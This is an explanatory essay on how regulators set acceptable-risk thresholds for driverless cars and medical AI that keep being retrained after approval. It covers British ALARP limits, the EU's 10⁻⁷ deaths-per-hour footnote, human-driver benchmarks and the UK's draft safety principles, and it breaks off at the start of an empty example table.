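# Setting acceptable-risk thresholds for systems that keep learning after approval

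## What a risk threshold is, and what it means for a system to keep learning

An acceptable-risk threshold is the highest level of risk at which a regulator will allow a product into use. Engineers also call it an acceptance criterion, and they call the danger that remains after every safety measure the residual risk. Cars crash and diagnostic tests miss tumours, so a rule against all failure would amount to a ban, and somebody has to decide how much failure to accept. Regulators developed their methods for deciding this on products that change little after approval, such as bridges and pacemakers. Machine learning, in which a computer works out its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer, has produced driving systems and diagnostic programs that their makers keep changing for years.

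Suppose a regulator tests version 1 of a driving system, finds it safe enough and approves it. The maker keeps collecting data from the road, retrains the system and sends each new version to customers' cars over the air. A year later the cars run version 12, which the regulator has never tested. The regulator may have approved only the exact software in the test cars, in which case the approval lapsed with version 2. It may have approved a level of safety that every later version must also reach, in which case someone has to check that each one does. Or it may have approved the company, based on its methods for testing its own work.

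Something close to this is happening in Europe. In April 2026 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, a system that drives the car while a human driver stays responsible. The RDW had examined it for more than a year and a half, on a test track and on public roads. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the RDW did more than 1,000 test runs of its own and compared data from cars with the system against data from recent Teslas without it. In November it approved a set of changes. One cut the maximum amount by which drivers can let the car exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The system was also renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. The RDW held that the original approval still applied and needed no amendment, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a report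 by the Chinese news site IT之家. Ten EU countries had accepted the system by then. All the member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group.

That case was easy because a smaller speed margin makes the car more cautious, and anyone can see what changed. When a company retrains the driving model, it changes a vast number of numerical settings, and nobody can tell by reading them what the car will now do differently at a junction.

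### The four parts of a threshold

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a risk in *ALARP "at a glance"* as the likelihood that a hazard will do harm, together with a measure of that harm. For example, it puts the risk of a fatal accident at work in Great Britain at less than one in 100,000 per worker per year. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) also starts by defining risk in terms of probability and severity, a definition it takes from international engineering standards.

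To set a risk threshold, a regulator has to specify the kind of harm, the unit of exposure, the limit, and how confident it must be that the system is within the limit.

The kind of harm may be a death, an injury or a missed cancer. The unit of exposure may be a mile, an hour, a patient or a year of work, and the choice of unit can change how safe a system appears. Suppose one car averages 60 miles an hour on motorways and another averages 20 in town. If they crash equally often per hour, the motorway car has a third as many crashes per mile.

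A limit can be a comparison rather than a number. Nolte and colleagues examined two sets of approval rules for automated vehicles, a United Nations regulation and an EU one, and found that neither defines risk or safety. Both do define "unreasonable" risk, as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. This definition provides a benchmark but no unit or figure. Nolte and colleagues also warn that engineers use "safe" to mean free from unreasonable risk, while dictionaries lean towards the absence of any risk. A regulator who wrote rules with the dictionary sense in mind could keep automated cars off the road altogether, since a car can avoid every risk only by giving up much of its use as transport.

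Required confidence is the part of a risk threshold that people most easily leave out. "One death per 100 million miles" specifies a harm, a unit and a limit, but not how sure a regulator must be that a system meets the limit. Two regulators could therefore apply it to the same fleet and reach different decisions. Suppose the fleet has driven 200 million miles with one death. A regulator who wants only the best estimate would approve it, because the observed rate is half the limit. A regulator who wants 95% confidence would refuse. A system exactly at the limit would average two deaths over that distance, and if deaths occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none or one is e⁻² × (1 + 2), or about 41%. Even a system twice as deadly as the limit allows would do as well about 9% of the time. If nobody else died, the second regulator would keep refusing until the fleet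 had covered about 474 million miles.

The HSE can leave statistical confidence out of its workplace figure because the figure draws on a whole country's workforce, so chance has little effect on it. A new driving system has no comparable record, and after each update it is unclear how much of the old record still applies.

### Whose risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person comes to harm over some period. Societal risk is the harm to a population as a whole, and specialists use the term especially for single events that hurt many people at once. Two chemical plants, each with 150 people living nearby, can pose the same individual risk but differ in societal risk. At the first, each resident might face a one-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in a small, unconnected accident. At the second, there might be the same yearly chance of a single explosion that kills all 150.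 The expected number of deaths per year is the same at both plants, yet few people would regard them as equally acceptable. The HSE tells its staff that they may also need to consider how the public feels about a risk when working on high hazards.

Whether deaths come singly or together matters more for software than for human drivers, who mostly make their mistakes one at a time. Cars that run the same program can share the same fault, and an update can introduce it to all of them overnight. A limit on deaths per mile treats both cases the same.

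An average can also hide a group that fares badly. The "overall" risk in the UN and EU definition covers both vehicle occupants and other road users, but the wording does not settle whether fewer passenger deaths may offset more pedestrian deaths. In medicine, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a test program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, differed by up to 12 percentage points between age groups or between the sexes. They considered this gap small, and it was within all their fairness limits, though a patient in the worse-served group might disagree that it is small.

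Some regulators of industrial pollution have gone to the other extreme and set limits for the "maximally exposed individual". Econlib, an online economics library, describes this person as someone who lives within 200 metres of the plant for seventy years. John Graham, a risk analyst at Harvard, objected that nobody had seriously proposed applying so strict a limit to someone hypothetical. His objection is reasonable for hypothetical people, but a regulator can separately measure the risk to real groups such as pedestrians and elderly patients.

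### Locked, retrained and continuously learning systems

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, set out the basic terms in a 2019 discussion paper, the *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and use does not change it. Even a complex algorithm, such as a large neural network that learned from a million scans, is locked once its maker stops adjusting it.

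The FDA divides change in an adaptive algorithm into two stages. In the learning stage, the algorithm learns a new way to behave, for instance from cases added to its training data. In the updating stage, the new version goes into use. The remaining kinds of system differ in what happens between those stages. With a periodically retrained system, the maker collects data from use, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. A continuously learning system changes its own behaviour during use, without a separate release.

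Each release of a periodically retrained system is locked, so a regulator can in principle test it, and the only difficulty is that new releases keep coming. A continuously learning system has no fixed version to test. Two hospitals that bought the same product in January could be using different systems by March, because each copy has learned from different patients.

Afdideh and colleagues first retrained the sepsis program five times on growing amounts of data from one hospital, and its sensitivity stayed between 74% and 75%. Later they deliberately fed it 25,000 corrupted records. Sensitivity fell to 43%, and the new version failed the check they had placed before release. If the program had been learning during use without that check, the new version would have gone straight into use on the ward. Because the researchers engineered the failure, the experiment shows what a check before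 release is for, but not how often a real hospital would need one.

### What is in use in 2026

Afdideh and colleagues count more than 1,500 FDA-authorised medical devices that use machine learning, and describe such devices as "generally locked" once authorised. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review that covers most of the FDA's busiest category, likewise reports that most FDA-cleared radiology tools keep fixed parameters, and that a developer who retrains one has to validate and redeploy it.

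Other countries are at least as strict. China's regulator, the NMPA, does not allow a device to learn while doctors are using it, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence medical devices* notes that Japan's regulator, like China's, tends to approve the locked version of an algorithm. EU law has no explicit provision for self-learning algorithms, and *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* suggests that this gap may lead makers to freeze their models.

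The law partly explains this. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). But the FDA now lets makers agree certain future changes with it in advance, and *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most do not.

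The evidence for cars is less direct, but it supports the same conclusion. Tesla says it trained FSD Supervised on billions of kilometres of real driving, as Electrek (2026) reported, and the November changes reached customers as a release that the RDW had assessed. International rules also require a carmaker to run a management system for software updates. According to the RDW's *Software updates*, the RDW or a technical service it appoints audits that system before issuing a certificate. These procedures presuppose that new behaviour arrives in separate releases. As far as the public evidence shows, cars that keep learning as they drive are still mostly hypothetical, so the practical problem is later releases, such as a version 12.

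### "How safe is safe enough?"

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society had already found acceptable balances between benefit and danger by trial and error, so accident records should reveal them. From those records, he inferred that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that acceptable risk grows with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people will tolerate eight times the risk for double the benefit. These figures did not hold up when Otway and Cohen refitted the same data in *Revealed Preferences* (1975). They got a power of 1.8 for voluntary risks and about six for involuntary risks, the latter after dropping one of only four data points. The two curves crossed, so there was no constant factor of 1,000 between them.

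In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The members generally thought current risks were too high. They saw little relation between existing risks and benefits, although they would accept higher risks for greater benefits. This sample cannot represent a country, but its answers undercut Starr's starting point, because people may put up with a risk for decades without accepting it.

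Regulators of driving and medicine face three main views of how to set the limit on acceptable risk. Some people want a number, often combined with a duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Others would compare the machine with the human it replaces and require a positive risk balance, meaning less harm overall. A third group wants an argued case for each system and no general figure. People also disagree about learning. Some would freeze a system and approve it again after each change, while others would approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can show that a system meets a very low failure rate, and whether that evidence still holds after the next update. The rest is about whether the limit should be stricter if the public judges a machine's errors more harshly than a person's.

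## The view that regulators should set a numerical limit

In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for Suffolk, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk was tolerable. Until then, experts had largely kept such questions to themselves. Some thought the figures were too uncertain for anyone else to follow, and others thought public discussion would only provoke objections. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), the HSE sided with Layfield and wrote that the final judgement belongs to the people who bear the risk, who are entitled to the best technical advice in making it.

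Layfield's point is still the best argument for a numerical limit. A cyclist who shares the road with a driverless taxi can't tell whether she would agree that it is "safe enough" unless the regulator says how much risk that allows. If the limit is one death per ten million hours, she can compare that with other risks in her life and object to it.

A limit on individual risk that applies to everybody also protects people whom cost-benefit analysis could leave in serious danger. Suppose a driverless bus service would prevent twenty deaths a year across a city but seriously endanger the residents of one street, where its sensors work poorly. Adding up lives favours the service. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) notes that this kind of reasoning puts no upper bound on the risk that any one person may have to bear.

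To apply its limits, the HSE assesses the risk to several "hypothetical persons", each representing a group with a particular kind of exposure. Near a nuclear site, one might be a child who never leaves the closest house, and another someone who eats a lot of the local food most likely to be contaminated. This method prevents an employer from making a dangerous job look safe by replacing the workers every few months, because the hypothetical worker stays for the whole period.

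Numerical limits also make decisions predictable. When a developer wants to build houses near a chemical plant, the HSE advises against permission if the risk of death to a hypothetical resident is above 10 in a million per year. It raises no safety objection if the risk is below 1 in a million, and between the two it looks more closely at the size of the site and who would live there. A developer can therefore work out the likely advice before buying the land.

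### The British limits

The British limits are stated as a person's chance of dying in a year, and they divide risks into three regions.

The top region, "unacceptable", begins at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who bear the risk for the benefit of society as a whole. The HSE would rule out an activity in this region whatever its benefits, unless someone can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Rescue work by the emergency services can be a short-term exception.

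The bottom region, called "broadly acceptable", covers risks below 1 in a million for both workers and the public. The HSE does not usually ask for further precautions in this region, although the legal duty to take any that are reasonably practicable still applies.

Risks in between are "tolerable", which in this framework means that people live with them for the sake of some benefit, while keeping them under review and reducing them further where possible. Accepting a risk, by contrast, means taking it more or less as it is. A risk in the middle region is therefore tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

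In 2001 the HSE proposed a separate limit for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site counts as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The HSE warned that this figure might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The figure might also not suit a software fault that reaches a whole fleet of cars overnight.

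The HSE calls all these limits guidelines for people to interpret with common sense, and says that the upper ones "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the workers' limit. The HSE also sometimes acts on risks below 1 in a million. In the late 1990s gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year, but the HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants faced a higher risk than average.

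Most decisions therefore concern the middle region. An inspector starts with established good practice and expects a company to follow it regardless of the risk estimates. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the company has to fit one even if the machine runs for five minutes a day. New technology may have no established good practice. In that case, the company has to explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it has not done so, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. The agency has since withdrawn that guidance, which covered major chemical hazards.

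### Gross disproportion

The legal test for a good answer to the second question comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". A mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave the precaution out only after showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

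In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, as the HSE explains to its staff, the company must adopt the measure unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits, so a measure can be compulsory even when it costs more than it is worth. ALARP also differs in placing the burden of proof on the company. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant, since otherwise a struggling firm could run a more dangerous site than a rich one.

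UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the HSE's view from an association of pipeline operators, puts the test as a formula. A company may leave a measure out if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

Calculating the benefit requires putting a price on preventing a death. British officials use a figure based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. A figure of £1 million means that the average person would pay about £10 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. In 2002 a minister told Parliament that the government used £1.14 million for both roads and railways (Hansard, 2002). By 2008 the figure was about £1.65 million. It rises with national income, so today's figure would be higher.

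The HSE's method is easy to apply to vehicles, although the HSE does not approve them. Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless taxis for 3,000 hours a year each, and they cause an average of 0.3 deaths a year. Adding a sensor to each taxi would halve that. Over ten years this would prevent 1.5 deaths, worth about £2.5 million at the 2008 value. The sensor costs £6,000 per taxi, or £6 million for the fleet.

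The cost is 2.4 times the benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the sensor. Under ALARP the answer depends on the disproportion factor. If the factor is 2, the company may leave the sensor out. If it is 3, the company must fit it. If it is 10, the company would have to fit it even at a price of £24,000 per taxi. (A full analysis would also count injuries, subtract any savings on repairs and discount later years.)

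British regulators have only rules of thumb and their own judgement for choosing the factor, which is one of the most important numbers in their framework. Nuclear inspectors start from figures that the HSE gave the Sizewell inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The HSE says it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion becomes gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. The withdrawn chemical guidance assumed that the factor should rise from at least 1 to perhaps 10 as the risk approaches the intolerable limit, but said it was "still unclear" how it should rise.

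### The EU's figure for driverless vehicles

The best-known risk figure for driverless vehicles is in a footnote to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers approval of the automated driving system in fully automated vehicles. Point 7.1.1 of its Annex II requires the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art in technology, where such information is available. The footnote to "existing accident data" suggests that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, "could be considered" for bringing these systems to market. It also allows other measures and methods if the manufacturer can show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

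The footnote falls well short of a limit set by a regulator. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the Commission's research centre, calls it "merely one example" of how to use accident data. Manufacturers may instead count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or use a qualitative criterion. They also choose which human-driven service to compare with, such as taxis for a robotaxi or buses for a shuttle. The approval authority then judges the manufacturer's case. The criterion can therefore differ between manufacturers, which would not satisfy someone who wants a limit because it is the same for everybody.

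The Commission cites accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU as the source of the figure, and Ciuffo and colleagues repeat this without showing the arithmetic. The calculation might resemble one using British data. The transport research company TRL (2026) reported that Great Britain had 1,538 road deaths in 2025, or four for every billion vehicle miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 10⁻⁷ deaths per vehicle hour, so the EU's figure is roughly the rate at which ordinary traffic kills people in Britain.

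The regulation's first big revision left the figure unchanged. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March, mainly to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of car that parks itself. It changed three articles and Annex III and added an annex on parking, but did not change Annex II or its footnote. For parking, the European Commission set an absolute requirement instead of a rate. Within the test conditions, the system must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path. Such a requirement is easier to write for a car that may not exceed 30 km/h than for one on a motorway.

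Because the figure is per hour, its strictness depends on speed. At 50 km/h a vehicle takes 20 million hours to cover a billion kilometres, so 10⁻⁷ per hour allows two deaths over that distance. At 100 km/h it allows one, and at 25 km/h it allows four. The British rate for 2025 works out at about 2.5 deaths per billion kilometres. A slow city shuttle could therefore meet the EU's figure while killing more people per kilometre than British traffic does, even though slow vehicles ought to kill fewer.

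The figure can also be compared with the British limits. A passenger who spends 400 hours a year in such vehicles, a little over an hour a day, would face a yearly risk of death of at most 400 × 10⁻⁷, or 4 in 100,000. The true risk would be lower, since some of the people killed would be outside the vehicle. Even the maximum is below the public limit of 10 in 100,000, but it is 40 times the level that the HSE treats as broadly acceptable, which puts it in the ALARP region.

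The taxis in the sensor example cause 0.3 deaths in three million hours, so they meet the EU's figure exactly. An inspector applying the British framework would still ask what more the company could do. With the risk this close to the upper limit, a disproportion factor nearer 10 than 2 seems right, and the company would have to fit the sensor. The EU rule's reference to state-of-the-art technology is similar, but less demanding than the British duty to show gross disproportion.

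### Numbers in aviation and medicine

People who want a numerical limit on the risk from driverless cars often point to aviation. European and American guidance on certifying large aircraft says that any catastrophic failure condition, typically one that would destroy the aircraft and kill most of those aboard, should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The regulators derived this figure from accident records. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and allotted each a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

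The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to a single failure condition. The total for all failure conditions is 10⁻⁷, the same as the EU's figure for driverless cars, so aircraft are not required to be a hundred times safer. The aviation total is a limit on accidents, each of which may kill hundreds of people, while the EU's figure is a limit on deaths. A single passenger's risk per hour is about the same under both, though an aircraft travels much farther in that hour.

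Aviation is also a weaker precedent than it seems because regulators treat software differently from hardware. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a valve fails and calculate the chance that two fail together, but regulators do not expect them to do this for mistakes in software. Instead, regulators require a development process that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences get worse. A driverless car relies almost entirely on software to make decisions, so the 10⁻⁹ figure applies least to the part of the car that replaces the driver.

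In medicine, a learning system called IDx-DR did have to meet numerical limits. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a specialist looking at the images. Before its main trial, the researchers required its sensitivity to exceed 85% and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, to exceed 82.5%. Both limits are necessary because a program could reach perfect sensitivity by referring every patient to a specialist.

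Michael Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites to test a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, and published the results in 2018. The program's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. The FDA authorised it that April. In a clinic where 100 out of 1,000 patients had retinopathy, those rates would mean about 13 missed cases and 84 unnecessary referrals.

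IDx-DR shows the benefits of numerical limits. The researchers could not change the minimum scores after seeing the data, and anyone can compare the results with them. But only about 200 of the patients whose results counted had the disease, so the estimate of sensitivity was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. The program passed because the best estimate was above 85%. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that the true sensitivity was above 85% would have rejected it.

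### Where the numbers come from

Critics can fairly say that these limits were copied from risks people already ran. In 1988 the HSE put the yearly risk of death for the most exposed groups in industries such as mining at 1 in 1,000, which is also the limit for workers. It put the risk from gas fires and explosions at home at 1 in a million, which is where the broadly acceptable region begins. It noted that traffic killed over 5,000 people a year, or about 1 in 11,000 of the population, which is close to the limit for the public. The limit for disasters similarly goes back to a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be "just tolerable".

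This is a more careful version of Chauncey Starr's method, and it is open to the same objection. A limit copied from existing risks would preserve levels of danger that, for example, the people questioned by Fischhoff and colleagues generally thought too high.

Defenders of the British limits can reasonably reply that the numbers drawn from accident tables were publicly reviewed before they came into force. The HSE published its nuclear paper in 1988, invited comments and printed them all. A second public inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, then examined the paper closely and broadly accepted it. When the agency extended the framework to other industries, it received more than 150 responses. People had a chance to reject the numbers, which matters more than where the numbers came from. There is less evidence of such review for the EU's footnote. In the regulation's preamble,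 the Commission mentions only the favourable opinion of a technical committee on motor vehicles.

Fixed numbers also go out of date. Britain's yearly road deaths have fallen from over 5,000 to 1,538, or about 1 in 44,000 people, but the limit for members of the public is still 1 in 10,000. A company that only had to stay below the limit could ignore decades of progress. ALARP is supposed to prevent this, because a precaution that was once too expensive may become cheap enough to be required, and an improved version of a program costs very little to install once it exists. The EU's figure comes with no such duty, although Ciuffo and colleagues suggest it may be good practice for manufacturers to tighten their criteria over time.

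The claim that anyone can check a number also needs qualifying. Demonstrating a rate of one death in ten million hours takes an enormous amount of driving, and the ALARP region has no final number to check. The nuclear industry has worked with published limits since 1988. These have narrowed the argument to that middle region, but companies and regulators still disagree about when a risk there is low enough. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) reports industry complaints that it can be hard to know when "enough evidence is enough". Companies sometimes respond with excessive caution, which adds cost and delay and in some cases increases another risk.

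For driverless cars, the more serious problem is that the EU's figure comes from all road deaths, including those caused by drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that such data do not clearly separate competent and careful drivers from others, and that fatal-crash data are especially skewed because the people in those crashes are not typical of competent and careful drivers. They suggest that a manufacturer could set itself a stricter limit to compensate.

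The difference could be large. Suppose that dangerous drivers account for a tenth of all hours on the road but half of all deaths. If the overall rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the rate for everyone else is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸. An automated system that just met the EU's figure would then be nearly twice as deadly as a careful driver. The regulation's wording does not clearly rule this out. Its definition of unreasonable risk refers to "a manually driven vehicle", without the words "competently and carefully". Careful drivers appear only in point 7.1.1, under which the manufacturer is to take them into account if it has the data.

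## The view that a machine should be at least as safe as a human

Every country lets people drive, although drivers kill and injure many people. A driverless car that does less harm than the drivers it replaces saves lives from its first day on the road. If a regulator holds out for a safer car, people will go on driving those miles themselves in the meantime, at greater risk.

Waiting for a machine much safer than a human could lead to many avoidable deaths. Suppose that driverless cars were 10% safer than human drivers and did a quarter of Britain's driving, and that deaths were spread evenly over the miles driven. The cars would prevent about 38 of the country's 1,538 yearly road deaths. If a regulator waited ten years for a car twice as safe as a human driver, about 380 more people would die, and approving the first car would not have prevented the regulator from approving the better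 one later. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made a well-known version of this argument in 2017.

A standard based on human performance avoids some of the problems with fixed limits because it gets stricter as drivers improve. It also lets the regulator judge whether a change would improve or worsen safety without deciding how many deaths are acceptable in the abstract.

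The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that society tolerates the way people drive. People put up with driving in general, but between 2009 and 2018 courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. So anyone who wants a machine to be as safe as a human has to specify what kind of driver they mean.

### From a German ethics commission to current law

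Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) popularized the term "positive risk balance" for the requirement that a machine do less harm than human drivers. The commission, chaired by former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Under its second rule, the state can justify licensing an automated system only if the system is expected to produce at least "a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Under its third rule, risks that the technology cannot avoid are no reason to keep a system off the road if the balance is positive.

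The Commission did not think a positive balance was enough. Its second rule puts the protection of individuals above all utilitarian considerations. Other rules require cars to prevent accidents wherever practically possible and to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Manufacturers must also keep improving the cars they have already delivered, where possible and reasonable, a requirement close to the British ALARP duty. The Commission would allow cars that learn while driving only if the learning makes them safer and they still meet the safety requirements for vehicle control.

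Regulators have since kept the comparison with humans but raised the standard of driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, takes a competently and carefully driven car as its benchmark. Nolte and colleagues point out that some crashes are still expected under the regulation. A system must avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, but the regulation assumes that the system can prevent only some of the collisions that a competent human could not. A broader UN regulation on automated driving would require safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". If adopted, it should come into force in early 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper.

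Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), sets two tests. The transport secretary must write principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The second test amounts to a positive risk balance.

A vehicle could pass either test and fail the other. A driverless taxi that drives as well as a careful person could still make the roads more dangerous if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, since buses are much safer than cars. A taxi that drives somewhat worse than a careful person could make the roads safer if it mainly replaced drunk drivers.

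### Three standards

Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on reforming the law, consulted on how safe an automated vehicle should be. Their joint report of January 2022 gives three options:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault;
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

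Of the 89 people and organisations that answered, 24 chose "safer than average", 22 chose "competent and careful", and only five chose the standard based on fault. The other 38 suggested variations or something else. Since respondents chose to take part, these numbers are weak evidence of the wider public's views, but the respondents' reasons are useful.

Several developers preferred the average driver as the safety standard. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, called this a realistic goal. Five AI, a British developer, warned that companies might be unable to meet a higher standard, or to prove that they had met it, before launch.

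Others wanted machines to beat the human average by a set margin. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested requiring them to be 5% better at first, then another 5% every two years. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometre on the same kinds of road, because the industry had promised a large reduction and should have to deliver it. If each of Reimer's steps means five percentage points, his requirement would take 28 years to reach 75%.

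Insurers and safety groups tended to prefer the careful driver as the standard. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, wanted the comparison to be with a competent human using the most advanced driver assistance on sale. Cycling UK said an automated vehicle should never drive in a way that would make a learner lose points in a driving test. Transport for London thought all three options were too low.

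The few supporters of the fault-based standard thought it would be easier to measure than careful driving and more demanding than the average. But a driver can be dangerous without being legally at fault. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a fleet of driverless taxis that are rear-ended twice as often as cars with human drivers, perhaps because they keep braking for no visible reason. The law would usually blame the driver behind, so the taxis could have a perfect record on fault while making the roads more dangerous. Koopman and Widen therefore want a fleet to do better than human drivers both on the crashes it causes and on all the crashes it is in.

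The Law Commissions left the choice to ministers because they thought that how much risk the public should accept was a political question. But they treated a positive risk balance as the minimum, since nobody in the project had argued that the benefits of automated vehicles would justify more road injuries.

They also made a good argument against using the average driver as the standard. The average includes drunk, drugged and disqualified drivers, so a system that merely matched it could occasionally crash the way a drunk driver does. A court can treat such a crash as a crime when a person causes it, but if a machine causes it and the fleet still meets the standard, the regulator would have to treat it as "an acceptable part of the enterprise".

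### The UK's draft principles

The Act allows ministers to demand more than careful and competent driving, but their draft principles of June 2026 set the minimum at "equivalent to" careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport says that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that when it asked what one would look like, people suggested many behaviours that others had already listed under careful and competent. A higher standard would also add British requirements to those in the UN regulation, which the department expects would slow down authorisation and delay the safety benefits. Since careful drivers are already safer than average, it thinks the lower standard will still improve road safety.

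The point about delay is reasonable, but the one about definitions is less convincing. "Half the crash rate of careful drivers" clearly defines a higher standard, although it would be hard to measure. The department also acknowledges that its earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving.

One attraction of the phrase "competent and careful driver" is that British law already uses it to judge human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes. Driving that falls below what people would expect of such a driver is careless, and driving that falls far below it is dangerous. But courts apply this test to a particular piece of driving, such as overtaking on a bend. They don't ask how many crashes a careful driver has per million miles, and no official table gives that rate.

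The draft principles focus on behaviour, as the courts do, and the department decided against a numerical target. A vehicle should keep control, anticipate hazards, obey traffic law, deal safely with other road users and adapt to the conditions. The RDW in the Netherlands is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, but it defines a careful and competent driver more precisely, as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

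The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the vehicles will together be as safe as careful drivers. This inference is fairly reliable for people, because someone who can handle a busy roundabout can nearly always recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, so an examiner can learn a lot from a short driving test. A machine might handle the roundabout perfectly and miss the pedestrian. The department says that automated vehicles may introduce different risks, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety for a machine than for a person.

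Under the tenth draft principle, a company that compares its vehicle with human drivers should use data from comparable places and circumstances. The data should sufficiently represent drivers in Great Britain who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". The choice of country matters because, according to the Law Commissions, some American states and EU countries have road death rates more than four times as high as Britain's. A car that halved the death rate in one of those places, but performed no better in Britain, would be twice as deadly as British drivers.

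Some people object to using humans as the benchmark. In its summary of 80 responses to the call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department reports a common criticism that comparing vehicles with human drivers could entrench an unambitious or poorly defined standard, especially if the benchmark is the average driver. Some respondents would judge a new vehicle by the quality of its design, testing and engineering, and compare it with humans only after it had been in service for a while.

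The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its response by early December. Lightwood, the responsible minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the final principles should come before it in 2027.

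### How the choice of human changes the verdict

Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis in a British city has 0.70 injury crashes per million miles. The figures in this example are invented, and we assume enough driving that chance doesn't affect them.

| Human drivers | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Crashes per million miles | Driverless fleet's rate in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
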